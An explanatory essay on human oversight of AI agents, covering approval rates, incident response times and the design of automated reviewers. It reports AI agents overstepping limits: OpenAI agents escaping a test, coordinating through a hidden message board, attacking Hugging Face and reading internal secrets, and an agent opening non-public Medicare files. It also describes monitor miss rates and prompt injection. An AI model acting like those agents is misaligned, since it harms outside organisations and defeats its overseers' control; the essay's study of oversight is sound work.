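Many companies may benefit little from faster agents. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) analysed 86 survey responses from people who build AI agents, all about systems already in use or on trial. Of those who answered the question about speed, 66% said their agent could take minutes or longer to respond, and only 5 of 20 teams in separate case studies needed answers in real time. Most wanted to raise productivity and save working hours. That still gives companies a reason to remove people, but they can weigh the wages saved against the mistakes that might result.

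Suppose a clerk who costs 30 euros an hour takes four minutes to check a payment, so each check costs 2 euros. If a check catches nine in ten wrong payments, and each wrong payment would cost 5,000 euros, checking saves money when more than about one payment in 2,250 is wrong. If the clerk catches only 13.6%, the rate at which Anthropic's testers stopped dangerous commands, checking saves money only when more than about one in 340 is wrong. A company with a reliable AI and inattentive reviewers may therefore be right, at least by its own accounts, to drop the checks. But the calculation uses an average loss, and a single wrong payment of 20 million euros would cancel the savings from skipping 10 million checks. The calculation also leaves out harm to anyone outside the company.

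In some work, waiting for a person causes harm. Suppose an intruder is copying 100 customer records a second from a company's server. If an analyst needs 15 minutes to confirm the attack and disconnect the server, the intruder copies 90,000 records. If a program disconnects it after 2 seconds, the intruder copies 200. The program will sometimes disconnect a server that nobody is attacking, but an engineer can reconnect it in a few minutes, whereas nobody can get stolen records back. This is a good case for letting AI act directly, but it depends on the AI having a narrow power whose effects are easy to reverse. It doesn't justify letting the same program delete files or attack the computer that the intruder seems to be using.

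Gwern accepts that regulation, unusual circumstances and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the move to agents, though he expects the pressure to remain. His argument seems right about trading and cyber defence, where seconds matter. It is less convincing about the payments office, where suppliers only need the money by the due date.

### How much AI already does without approval

AI systems have gained more ways to act. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to other software. Some tools only read or analyse information, while "action" tools change something, for example by editing a file or sending cryptocurrency. Action tools rose from 27% of total use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Most action tools supported work of medium importance, but tools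 for financial transactions were growing fast.

Stein measured use by downloads, which don't show whether an agent ever called a tool. A tool's ability to send money also doesn't show whether somebody has to approve each transfer.

In a survey by Pan and colleagues, 68% of deployed agents took at most 10 steps before a person intervened. Some teams gave agents no power to change anything. In one case study, an agent investigating faults could write reports for engineers but couldn't change the running system. Other teams let agents make changes only in an isolated copy of the system, where software checked the results first.

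The surveyed teams had deliberately accepted less capable agents in exchange for control, which is some evidence against the view that competition quickly removes people from oversight. However, respondents came largely through the researchers' professional networks and events, and the survey closed in October 2025. Even ten steps by an agent can do a lot of damage if one of them pays a thousand suppliers.

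Anthropic looked at what agents were actually doing in its February 2026 study of autonomy. It sampled 998,481 tool calls, each a single use of a tool by an agent, from customers who had built their own systems on its models. It had Claude classify them:

- 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions or a requirement for human approval.
- 73% appeared to involve a person in some way.
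- 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

At most 73% of the calls had human involvement, because Claude sometimes detected it where there was none, and involvement can mean much less than approval. At least 27% of the calls, or about 270,000, had no apparent human involvement. About 8,000 calls were apparently irreversible, and the figures don't show whether people were involved in all of those or none. A reversible action can still do lasting harm if nobody reverses it in time.

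People appeared to be involved in 87% of calls for the simplest goals and 67% for complex ones, such as writing a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run). Approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds, although a reviewer might be most useful for complex work.

New Claude Code users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rise from 5% of turns to about 9% (a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops). Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users are still monitoring the agent. That is plausible, but The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even these users let more than 90% of steps proceed without intervening.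 Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). A rise in interruptions therefore doesn't show that people are stopping more harmful actions.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest turns grew much longer. In October 2025, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than a threshold of just under 25 minutes. By January 2026 that threshold had risen to over 45 minutes, and it then fell somewhat. A user who starts a turn that long and goes to lunch may not notice a mistake for three-quarters of an hour.

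The study covers only Anthropic's models in late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic could see individual tool calls from its customers' systems but not whole tasks, and it couldn't tell real actions from tests. Customers' staff might also have reviewed the results later without Anthropic seeing it. Because the study sampled individual calls, agents that make many small code edits count for more than agents that take one important action.

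By June 2026, many Claude Code users had removed much of the requirement that they approve Claude's actions. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. It also found that 62% of users had at some point switched them off or told Claude not to ask again before running shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. Almost half of those who used Claude Code from the command line (49.5%) had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Such a rule can allow far more than it seems to. For instance, a rule that lets Claude run any Python program lets it do almost anything, because Claude can write the program.

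These settings show how often people gave up the right to approve actions, but not what the agents could affect. A programmer may switch the checks off when the agent is working in an isolated environment with nothing valuable in it, or when it is on the computer that holds her company's customer records. Like the experiment with testers, the figures were also used to support a product change. From 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans used the automated reviewer by default, unless the user or the company had chosen another setting. When the reviewer blocks an action, Claude typically tries a safer route or asks the user to allow it. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Actions that the reviewer allows take effect without a person acting first, so they are direct actuation with an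 automatic check.

On 22 October Anthropic announced that the same arrangement would become the default in most Claude apps the following week. Its published test results cover only Claude Code. In the February study, Anthropic noted that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and compare results before releasing them. It added that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort. Someone who lets an agent answer customers' emails has no such test and may learn of a mistake only when a customer replies.

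## Four incidents measured by how long people took to respond

The earlier examples assumed that the payments company needs 4 hours to stop its AI because that number makes the arithmetic easy. In a real incident, people may lose time because they overlook a warning, or because they understand it but don't know whether they are allowed to stop the system. Investigators and the companies involved have reconstructed four incidents closely enough to show where much of the time went. Two of them, the failures at the broker Knight Capital and aboard the Boeing 737 MAX, involved conventional software rather than AI. But that software acted without waiting for a person, so the people in charge faced the same problem as under direct actuation by an AI. The other two incidents happened in 2026 and involved OpenAI's agents.

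### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

In 2012 Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its SMARS program split incoming orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates those markets, described what went wrong in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

In the last days of July, Knight installed new code on the eight servers that ran SMARS, but a technician missed one. That server still contained Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new type of order switched it on by accident. Power Peg was supposed to stop trading once it had filled an order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counter that triggered the stop and had not tested whether Power Peg still worked.

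The market opened at 9:30. Over about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

The first warning came before any of those trades. From 8:01, another of Knight's systems sent a group of staff 97 automatic emails that named SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Anyone who understood the first one would have had 89 minutes to act before the trades began, about twice as long as the failure lasted.

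When trading opened, senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. If the unwanted positions grew at an even pace, they passed that limit in about a second. Nothing connected the limit to SMARS, so the program kept trading. The monitoring screen didn't show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the unwanted ones were coming from.

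Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS and no guidance for staff in such an emergency. Its engineers tried to repair the program while it went on trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, and Power Peg started up on those servers too. The SEC doesn't say when anyone at Knight understood the fault or decided to stop.

People could not have checked individual trades at 1,500 a second, but they could have limited the loss by disconnecting SMARS sooner. The failure cost about $10 million a minute on average, so disconnecting after 15 minutes might have saved roughly $300 million, although the real figure depends on the prices at which Knight later got out of its positions. But if the engineers who removed the code from the wrong servers had worked faster, they would have done that damage sooner. They needed a clear rule about when to disconnect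 a malfunctioning system, and the SEC criticised Knight for not giving them one.

The SEC also thought that people could have prevented the failure without having to act quickly. A second technician could have found the missed server before 1 August by double-checking the installation. Knight had already had a less costly warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that desk's system but did not consider more broadly whether its other systems could send wrong orders. The SEC later announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case over SMARS, without admitting or denying the findings.

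### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Ejere, Ethiopia, on 10 March 2019. Both crashed less than 15 minutes after takeoff, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, a function called MCAS moved the horizontal tail and repeatedly lowered the nose when it shouldn't have. The pilots had to work out what was happening and override MCAS.

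Boeing relied on them to do this when it assessed the aircraft's safety for certification. According to the magazine Flying, Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognise an MCAS fault as runaway trim, a familiar problem in which the tail keeps moving without a command, and would respond with a procedure they already knew. It therefore gave them no specific training on MCAS.

The crews responded differently. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in both investigations and published *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) before they ended. In a passage quoted by Aerospace America, the NTSB explained that several alerts at once can increase pilots' workload, and that the combination "did not trigger the accident pilots to immediately perform" the correct procedure. The pilots on the Ethiopian flight faced alarms they could see, hear and feel, according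 to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *NTSB cites competing pilot warnings and flawed safety assumptions on Boeing 737 Max* (2019).

In AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019), NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said that neither crew had responded as Boeing and the FAA, the American aviation regulator, had expected. The NTSB found that FAA guidance let manufacturers make such assumptions without clear direction on how several simultaneous alerts might affect pilots. The NTSB wanted tests of how pilots respond to all the possible alerts before the MAX returned to service, and Boeing hadn't run such tests the first time.

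The pilots knew too little about MCAS and had too many alarms to attend to at once, with only minutes to overcome either problem. They already had the authority to act, since a crew needs nobody's permission to override a faulty system. Reading each alarm faster might have saved them a few seconds, but knowing beforehand what MCAS did and what its failure would look like would probably have saved much more time.

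Boeing and the regulators had far longer to respond than the pilots did. The second crash came 132 days after the first, and authorities grounded the whole fleet only after that second crash, which finally limited the harm. The best time to find out how pilots would respond was during certification, before either crash, when a simulator session could last all day without putting anyone in danger.

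### The Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could break into software, with some safeguards switched off. The agents got out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have had no contact with one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

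OpenAI gives most of the times in its own technical report, also from August. Agents obtained the first confidential data from Hugging Face's working systems at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. They then ran code on 41 of the machines that process its datasets and downloaded four private collections of code. The last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team had cut off network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). The intrusion lasted about 57 and a half hours.

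The harm to Hugging Face's customers was small. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. Schneier noted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) that the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets, apparently related to the tests they were taking.

Hugging Face could have ended the intrusion sooner, and a faster reviewer would probably have reduced the harm. Several of its security tools produced signals during the attack, according to noze, but nobody put them together or raised their priority. The attack also ran over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. The log was also hard to review because it held more than 17,000 events. Staff used AI to reconstruct in hours what would usually take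 them days. Human intervention only partly explains how the attack ended, because many of the agents' runs had already stopped early on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why.

OpenAI hadn't connected its agents with the attack. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents had read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from a store inside OpenAI.

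On 20 July the responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had left on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion, and OpenAI realised that its agents were probably responsible. The intrusion had begun nine days earlier, and Hugging Face had ended it a week earlier. If OpenAI had responded to the alert on 19 July in five minutes instead of five hours, it might have protected its own secrets, but it would not have helped Hugging Face. The shutdown then took days. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with that family of models, but it found another copy running on 29 July.

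OpenAI had had several earlier chances:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when it should not have been able to.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the hacking test and saw that agents were using a message board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, after agents had overloaded a shared service, responders found that the agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and tightened the restrictions.

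OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

People investigated the June alert two weeks before the intrusion, so slow reactions don't explain this part of the delay. They had useful information but drew too mild a conclusion from it. OpenAI writes that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or its significance. The decision to continue may have looked more reasonable then than it does now, since agents often look for shortcuts in tests and rarely attack another company. Still, ending the tests on 27 June or 5 July would probably have prevented this intrusion, while deciding sooner to continue them would not have. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

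METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's response, so the account of what happened inside the company on 19 and 20 July relies largely on OpenAI's own statements.

### The Australian Medicare portal, June to September 2026

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent collecting Australian public health data opened non-public files on a government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government did not disclose this to the public until late September, as Coker reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026).

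OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August, while analysing what its models had been doing. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September, but OpenAI did not raise the intrusion at the meeting. OpenAI told the responsible agency, Services Australia, on 10 September, in a five-paragraph email to an address that staff checked once a day, according to HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI*, relaying Guardian Australia's reporting. Staff saw the email on 11 September, and the news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

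OpenAI therefore told the government 84 days after the intrusion. The agent had probably finished long before, so this isn't a response time in the sense used so far. OpenAI could not have responded by stopping the agent, because it didn't yet know about the intrusion. In its email, OpenAI wrote that the agent had read some internal files and settings and created a small test file. It had found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records or deleted anything. The harm seems to have stayed small because of what the agent happened to do, not because anybody intervened.

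Someone watching the agent in June might have stopped it, but few people watch an agent through a routine search for statistics. A faster reviewer in August would have been too late to keep the files private, but an earlier warning could still have helped Services Australia fix the weakness before someone else used it. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, later said that the time between the discovery of a weakness and its exploitation had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. If that is roughly right, a weakness reported to a mailbox that staff check once a day could be exploited before anyone reads the report.

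Until August, the delay came from missing information. After that, OpenAI knew enough to warn the government but had no legal deadline. Companies could decide whether to disclose such incidents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company should have informed those affected much earlier.

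In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including compulsory reporting within a fixed time, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. According to the same article, the agent broke no current law. The federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, called the hack minor.

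### Slow people or fast machines

At Knight and OpenAI, people had time to act, but either didn't look at the information or had no clear rule for what to do with it. Knight's staff had 89 minutes of warnings before the first wrong trade. OpenAI had two weeks between the June alert and the attack, and then waited at least ten days to tell Australia what it had found. The common explanation for failures like these, that machines act too fast for people, fits the cockpits best, where the pilots had only minutes.

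Speed still made the delays much more expensive. A human trader who misunderstood an instruction for 45 minutes might have bought many unwanted shares, but could not have made 4 million trades. Knight's staff may have hesitated no longer than other people would in a confusing emergency.

It is also easy to be unfair to the people who missed the warnings, because investigators know in hindsight which messages mattered. Knight's staff presumably received many other automatic messages that they were right to ignore. If a company treated every such message as an emergency, its staff would soon stop taking emergencies seriously.

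### Why four cases can't give a failure rate

Nobody can calculate how often people respond too late to any of these systems, because nobody knows how many times people had to respond. The four cases are included because they went wrong and left a public record. If an engineer at another broker had read a similar email at 8:05 and repaired the server, the SEC would have had no reason to write an order about it.

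The failures are hard to count. The 737 MAX could count as one faulty assumption or two crashes, and the Hugging Face intrusion as one attack or 700 misbehaving agents. Other failures may have stayed private where companies can choose what to disclose. These cases can show how a response goes wrong, but not whether this happens once in ten emergencies or once in ten thousand. A company could estimate the failure rate for its own staff by planting harmless errors and timing each response.

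In the table below, "no time" means the accounts cited above don't give a time. Knight's times are in New York time and Hugging Face's are in UTC.

| | Knight Capital | Boeing 737 MAX | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First available signal | 8:01, 1 August 2012 | Cockpit alarms on each flight | About 26 May 2026, at OpenAI | No time |
| Start of the harmful action | About 9:30 | Soon after take-off, 29 October 2018 and 10 March 2019 | 04:38, 11 July 2026 | 18 June 2026 |
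| People understood it | No time | Not soon enough to recover | Hugging Face: no time. OpenAI: 20 July | August 2026 |
| Decision to act | No time | Not soon enough to recover | Hugging Face: no time. OpenAI: by 17:37, 19 July | By 10 September, to tell the government |
| End of the harmful action | About 10:15 | The crash | 14:14, 13 July | No time |
| Time from start to end | About 45 minutes | Less than 15 minutes | About 57.5 hours | Unknown |
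| What ended it | Knight stopped sending orders | The crash; the grounding of the fleet prevented more | Hugging Face cut off access, after many runs had already stopped | No known human intervention |

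## Deciding which actions a person should review

An extra reviewer at Knight Capital or OpenAI would have added little without a clear rule for acting on the warnings. A reviewer's decision counts as oversight only if she has evidence she can use, time to consider it, and the authority to refuse, and if her refusal would change what happens.

### What a reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the view that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk. They argue that it works only if the person in charge of it meets four conditions, any of which a payments clerk could fail:

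- *Causal power* means that she can change the system or its effects in a way that matters. She lacks it if the bank has already sent the money when she presses "refuse".
- *Epistemic access* means that she knows enough about the situation, including what she could do about the risk. She lacks it if her screen shows the invoice but not the order.
- *Self-control* means that she can decide on an action and carry it through. She lacks it if the work is so dull that no normal person could keep their mind on it.
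- *Fitting intentions* means that she wants to reduce the risk. She may not if her bonus depends on how many payments she clears.

Sterz and colleagues hold that anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible, so effective oversight amounts to moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. They don't list time separately, presumably because a clerk with ten seconds per payment can't have the knowledge they already require. But a manager who used the list to plan the clerks' work could easily overlook time. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, makes timely intervention a separate component, alongside knowledge, observation and control.

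These conditions determine whether a clerk can stop a wrong payment, but she may meet them all and still miss one. Her detection rate measures how often she stops wrong payments.

### Blame without control

A person who lacks control over a system may still get the blame when it fails. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such a person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a **moral crumple zone**, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology.

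One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, so the operators judged it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but says that the people who designed the control room and managed the plant had shaped what the operators could know. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, the operators had causal power without epistemic access.

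People who have no meaningful choice may sense this themselves. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than those who had one. The payments office would put its clerks in the same position if the AI sent them 600 payments a day and recorded every click as an approval. If one payment went to a thief, the record would include the clerk's name but not the fact that she had 72 seconds to check the payment.

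### When a review is worth its cost

Even a well-equipped reviewer can't check everything. Let p be the chance that an action is harmful and H the size of the harm. Without a review, the expected loss is p × H. A reviewer with detection rate d reduces it to p × H × (1 − d), but the review costs c. It is therefore worthwhile when

p × H × d > c

Suppose one payment in a thousand is wrong, a clerk would stop half of the wrong ones, and a thorough check takes 8 minutes and costs 4 euros. Reviewing a 5,000-euro payment saves 0.001 × 5,000 × 0.5 = 2.50 euros on average, which is less than the 4 euros the check costs. Reviewing a 200,000-euro payment saves 100 euros on average. The average saving equals the cost at 8,000 euros, so the clerks should check payments above that amount and let smaller ones through without review.

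A review costs 4 euros only if the clerks have time to spare. At 8 minutes per review, the two clerks can do 90 a day. If 150 payments a day exceed 8,000 euros, each review displaces another, and the office should choose the 90 with the largest expected savings. If the smallest expected saving among those 90 is 12 euros, a review effectively costs 12 euros, and the threshold rises to 24,000. The manager can also use this figure to decide whether to hire, because another 8 minutes of a clerk's time would cost 4 euros and save almost 12. The effective cost is higher if each review tires the clerk and lowers d for the next one, as in Turan's simulation.

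The rule also helps decide who should review an action. For the licence with the five-year clause, the clerk's d is close to zero, so her review is worth nothing however large H is. Suppose that one licence in a hundred contains a clause that would cost the company 100,000 euros, and that a lawyer who charges 60 euros per review would find four in five of these clauses. The lawyer's review would save the company an average of 800 euros per licence, before her fee.

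An AI can sometimes help estimate p by reporting its uncertainty. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the AI produces a set of answers that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability. The system uses the answer if there is only one, and a person chooses if there are several. On some tasks, people and the system were more accurate together when people could choose only from the set. With this method, the payments AI could pay an invoice that matches one supplier and ask a person to review an invoice that might belong to any of three. But the method doesn't account for H, so a payment of 20 million euros with one matching supplier would go out without review.

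### Harm too rare to estimate

When errors are small and frequent, the office can estimate p and H from its own records, and a moderate mistake in the estimate costs little. For example, if the office estimates p at 0.1% but the true value is 0.2%, it might skip a 4-euro review of a 5,000-euro payment that would have saved 5 euros, losing 1 euro.

When harm is rare and severe, the company can't tell from its records whether a review is worthwhile. Suppose a faulty command could destroy the company's records along with the backups, at a cost of 50 million euros, and a reviewer would catch it half the time. If one command in ten million would cause this loss, a review saves 2.50 euros on average and isn't worthwhile. If one in 100,000 would, a review saves 250 euros. After 45,000 commands without such a loss, about a year's worth at 180 a day, the company can be 95% confident only that the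 chance is below about one in 15,000 per command. At that upper limit, a review would save nearly 1,700 euros.

A company that puts its best guess for p into the formula could therefore be wrong by a factor of several hundred and not find out until the records are gone. It seems safer to review every action whose H exceeds a fixed limit, and perhaps every irreversible action with serious effects, whatever the estimate of p. Reviewing ten such commands a day at 4 euros each costs about 10,000 euros a year.

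The estimates also shouldn't come from the agent that proposes the action. Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might do something dangerous, and one is that it misjudges how much the action will affect, such as by treating a shared system as a test system. An agent that makes this mistake would also report a low H.

### Single actions, plans, samples and finished work

Reviewing one action at a time lets a person stop a harmful step before it takes effect, but the person may miss the combined effect of several steps. Ten payments of 7,000 euros to the same new supplier would each fall below the 8,000-euro threshold. Anthropic's automated reviewer partly avoids this problem by treating a chain of linked commands as one action. If an agent writes a program and then runs it, the reviewer examines the program's contents.

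A plan shows how an agent's steps fit together, and a person can review it once instead of reviewing fifty separate actions. Its main weakness is that the agent may not follow it. According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to take a single action, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they examine plans more closely.

They may well do so, but the two percentages don't prove it. People can reject a plan because they want a different method or a smaller change. A request to run one command leaves less to disagree about. Suppose 1,000 plans include five dangerous ones. Users could reject 390 because they dislike the approach and still approve all five. A fair comparison would need dangerous steps planted in plans as well as in single requests, but Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers covered only single requests.

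Checking a random sample is a good way to find a widespread fault. If an error in the supplier database makes one payment in five wrong, a clerk who checks 20 payments and catches nine in ten of the wrong ones she checks has a 98% chance of stopping at least one. If only one of the day's 600 payments is wrong, the same 20 checks give her a 3% chance of stopping it. An office can use samples to learn how reliable its AI usually is, but it will probably miss a single wrong payment, even one of 20 million euros.

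A person can wait to review work until it is finished if its effects stay contained until someone releases it. Anthropic's automated reviewer lets Claude edit files inside a project without a check, because the user can inspect and undo the edits later. At Nuro, which Anthropic cites as a customer, agents work overnight and engineers review their pull requests in the morning. This would not work for payments or emails, which would take effect before the morning review.

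### How an automated reviewer works

Anthropic's program first allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file. It passes riskier ones to an AI model, which gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. The model then reasons at length about any action it flagged, and can still allow it.

For an earlier version of the program, Anthropic published the rates of both false alarms and misses:

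| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, among 10,000 real ones | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, in 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions missed, in 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also lets through more of the dangerous actions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic writes that a 17% miss rate is a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all checks, but arguably a step backwards for those who review every action carefully.

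A company could also use such a program to choose which payments people review. Suppose it checked 10,000 payments, ten of them wrong, with the same error rates. It would stop about 8 wrong payments and 40 correct ones, and at 8 minutes each the clerks could review all 48 in a morning. About one in six of the payments they reviewed would be wrong, instead of one in a thousand, so they would see errors more often and be less likely to miss them. About two wrong payments would still go through without review.

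Outside companies have tested the program at Anthropic's request. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real programming sessions. The program's overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic used some of these attacks to strengthen it. The miss rate also fell on a set of attacks that Anthropic had never had access to.

Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions to the agent in something it will read, such as a web page. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against recent Claude models with the automated reviewer, but the reviewer made little difference, because the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average without it. OpenAI's equivalent reduced the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%, and OpenAI has since released a newer version.

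### AI that helps a person judge

An AI can also help a reviewer without replacing her. In a **critique**, a model lists possible faults in a proposed action and the person checks them. This is useful when a fault is easier to confirm than to find. The clerk who approved the licence had never seen the contract, but she could have followed a note that quoted the five-year clause and gave the page. But if the critique lists no faults, a reviewer may check less carefully than she would alone. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having reviewers record their own view before they see an AI's recommendation, so that it can't sway their first judgement.

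In a **debate**, one model argues for the action, another argues against it, and a person decides. The method relies on false claims being easier to expose than to defend. If that is true, debate could make up for people's difficulty in rejecting inaccurate claims, which were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. Participants heard only one side, so the experiments don't show how well people would judge a debate. Debate won't expose an error that both models share, because neither will challenge it.

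Both methods take up the reviewer's time. If reading two sides of an argument lengthens an 8-minute check to 12 minutes, and the clerks have no time to spare, the detection rate has to rise from 50% to more than 75% for debate to prevent more harm per minute. Anthropic's evaluations don't show whether critique or debate could raise a reviewer's detection rate that much, because the program allowed or blocked actions without a person deciding.

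### Errors that both systems make

An automated reviewer may make the same mistakes as the system it checks, especially if the same company trained both on similar data. If the payments AI wrongly accepts a forged letter as proof that a supplier has changed banks, a second AI may accept it too, in which case the second check adds little protection.

Anthropic's account of the program's misses partly supports this objection. In most of the misses it examined, the program had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. In one example, the user's request to "clean up the PR" didn't mention force-pushing, which overwrites the shared history of the code. The agent had presumably taken the request as permission to force-push, and the program then made the same mistake.

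One reply is that the two systems only have to fail on different actions, which a company can make more likely by giving them different information. Anthropic's program receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the text the agent has read. The agent therefore can't persuade the program to approve something, and an instruction hidden in a web page never reaches it. When Anthropic included this material, the program became worse at spotting actions that went too far. The experiment with testers suggested that human reviewers aren't fully independent of the program either.

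This reply works well against persuasion and hidden instructions, but not against a misreading of the user's own words, because both systems receive those words. For some errors, the company can use an ordinary program that interprets nothing. A rule that compares the account number on the invoice with the one on file will stop the forged letter's payment however any AI interprets the letter, provided the AI can't change the file.

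People still have to check an automated reviewer. In a statement of research priorities by more than 100 contributors, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) warn that AI developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, and that their staff may struggle to understand and verify that oversight. Testing an automated reviewer is much less work than reviewing every action. A person who spends a week writing 200 dangerous commands to test the reviewer can reuse them on each new version. She should retest each version because, as Reid and colleagues caution, some oversight techniques depend on properties of current models that may not last.

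### What the flagged sessions leave out

Shared errors can also distort the measurements. Anthropic compared flagged sessions and found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of those under manual approval and 2.4% of those under automated review. An AI model graded the harm and judged how explicitly the user had asked for it. If that model, like the program, read too much into requests such as the one about cleaning up, it would have counted some of the program's failures as harm that the user had requested.

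A larger problem is how the sessions were selected. They came only from accounts that had agreed to share their data, and Anthropic doesn't report how often its safety systems flagged manual and automated sessions. If they flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 automated ones, there would be 6.3 seriously harmful sessions per 10,000 under manual approval and 7.2 under automated review, which reverses the result. If they flagged both kinds equally often, the rate of seriously harmful sessions would be much lower under automated review, though users still chose their own mode.

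### How many reviews one person should do

A workload ceiling limits how many reviews a person does before she takes a break or switches tasks. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts that divide long-running work among several people. They also list measurable signs that a reviewer may be losing attention: her reviews get shorter while her approval rate stays the same, or she spends no longer on complicated actions than on simple ones. They haven't tested this advice on people who review agents.

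A suitable number of invoices may be far too many contracts, so each organisation has to find its own ceiling. Planted errors can help. At 8 minutes per review, each clerk does 45 reviews a day. Suppose the manager spreads 300 planted errors evenly through the clerks' days and finds this:

| Reviews in the day | Planted errors stopped |
|---|---|
| 1–15 | 88 of 100 |
| 16–30 | 84 of 100 |
| 31–45 | 61 of 100 |

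The drop after the 30th review is too large to be chance, so 30 looks like a sensible ceiling.

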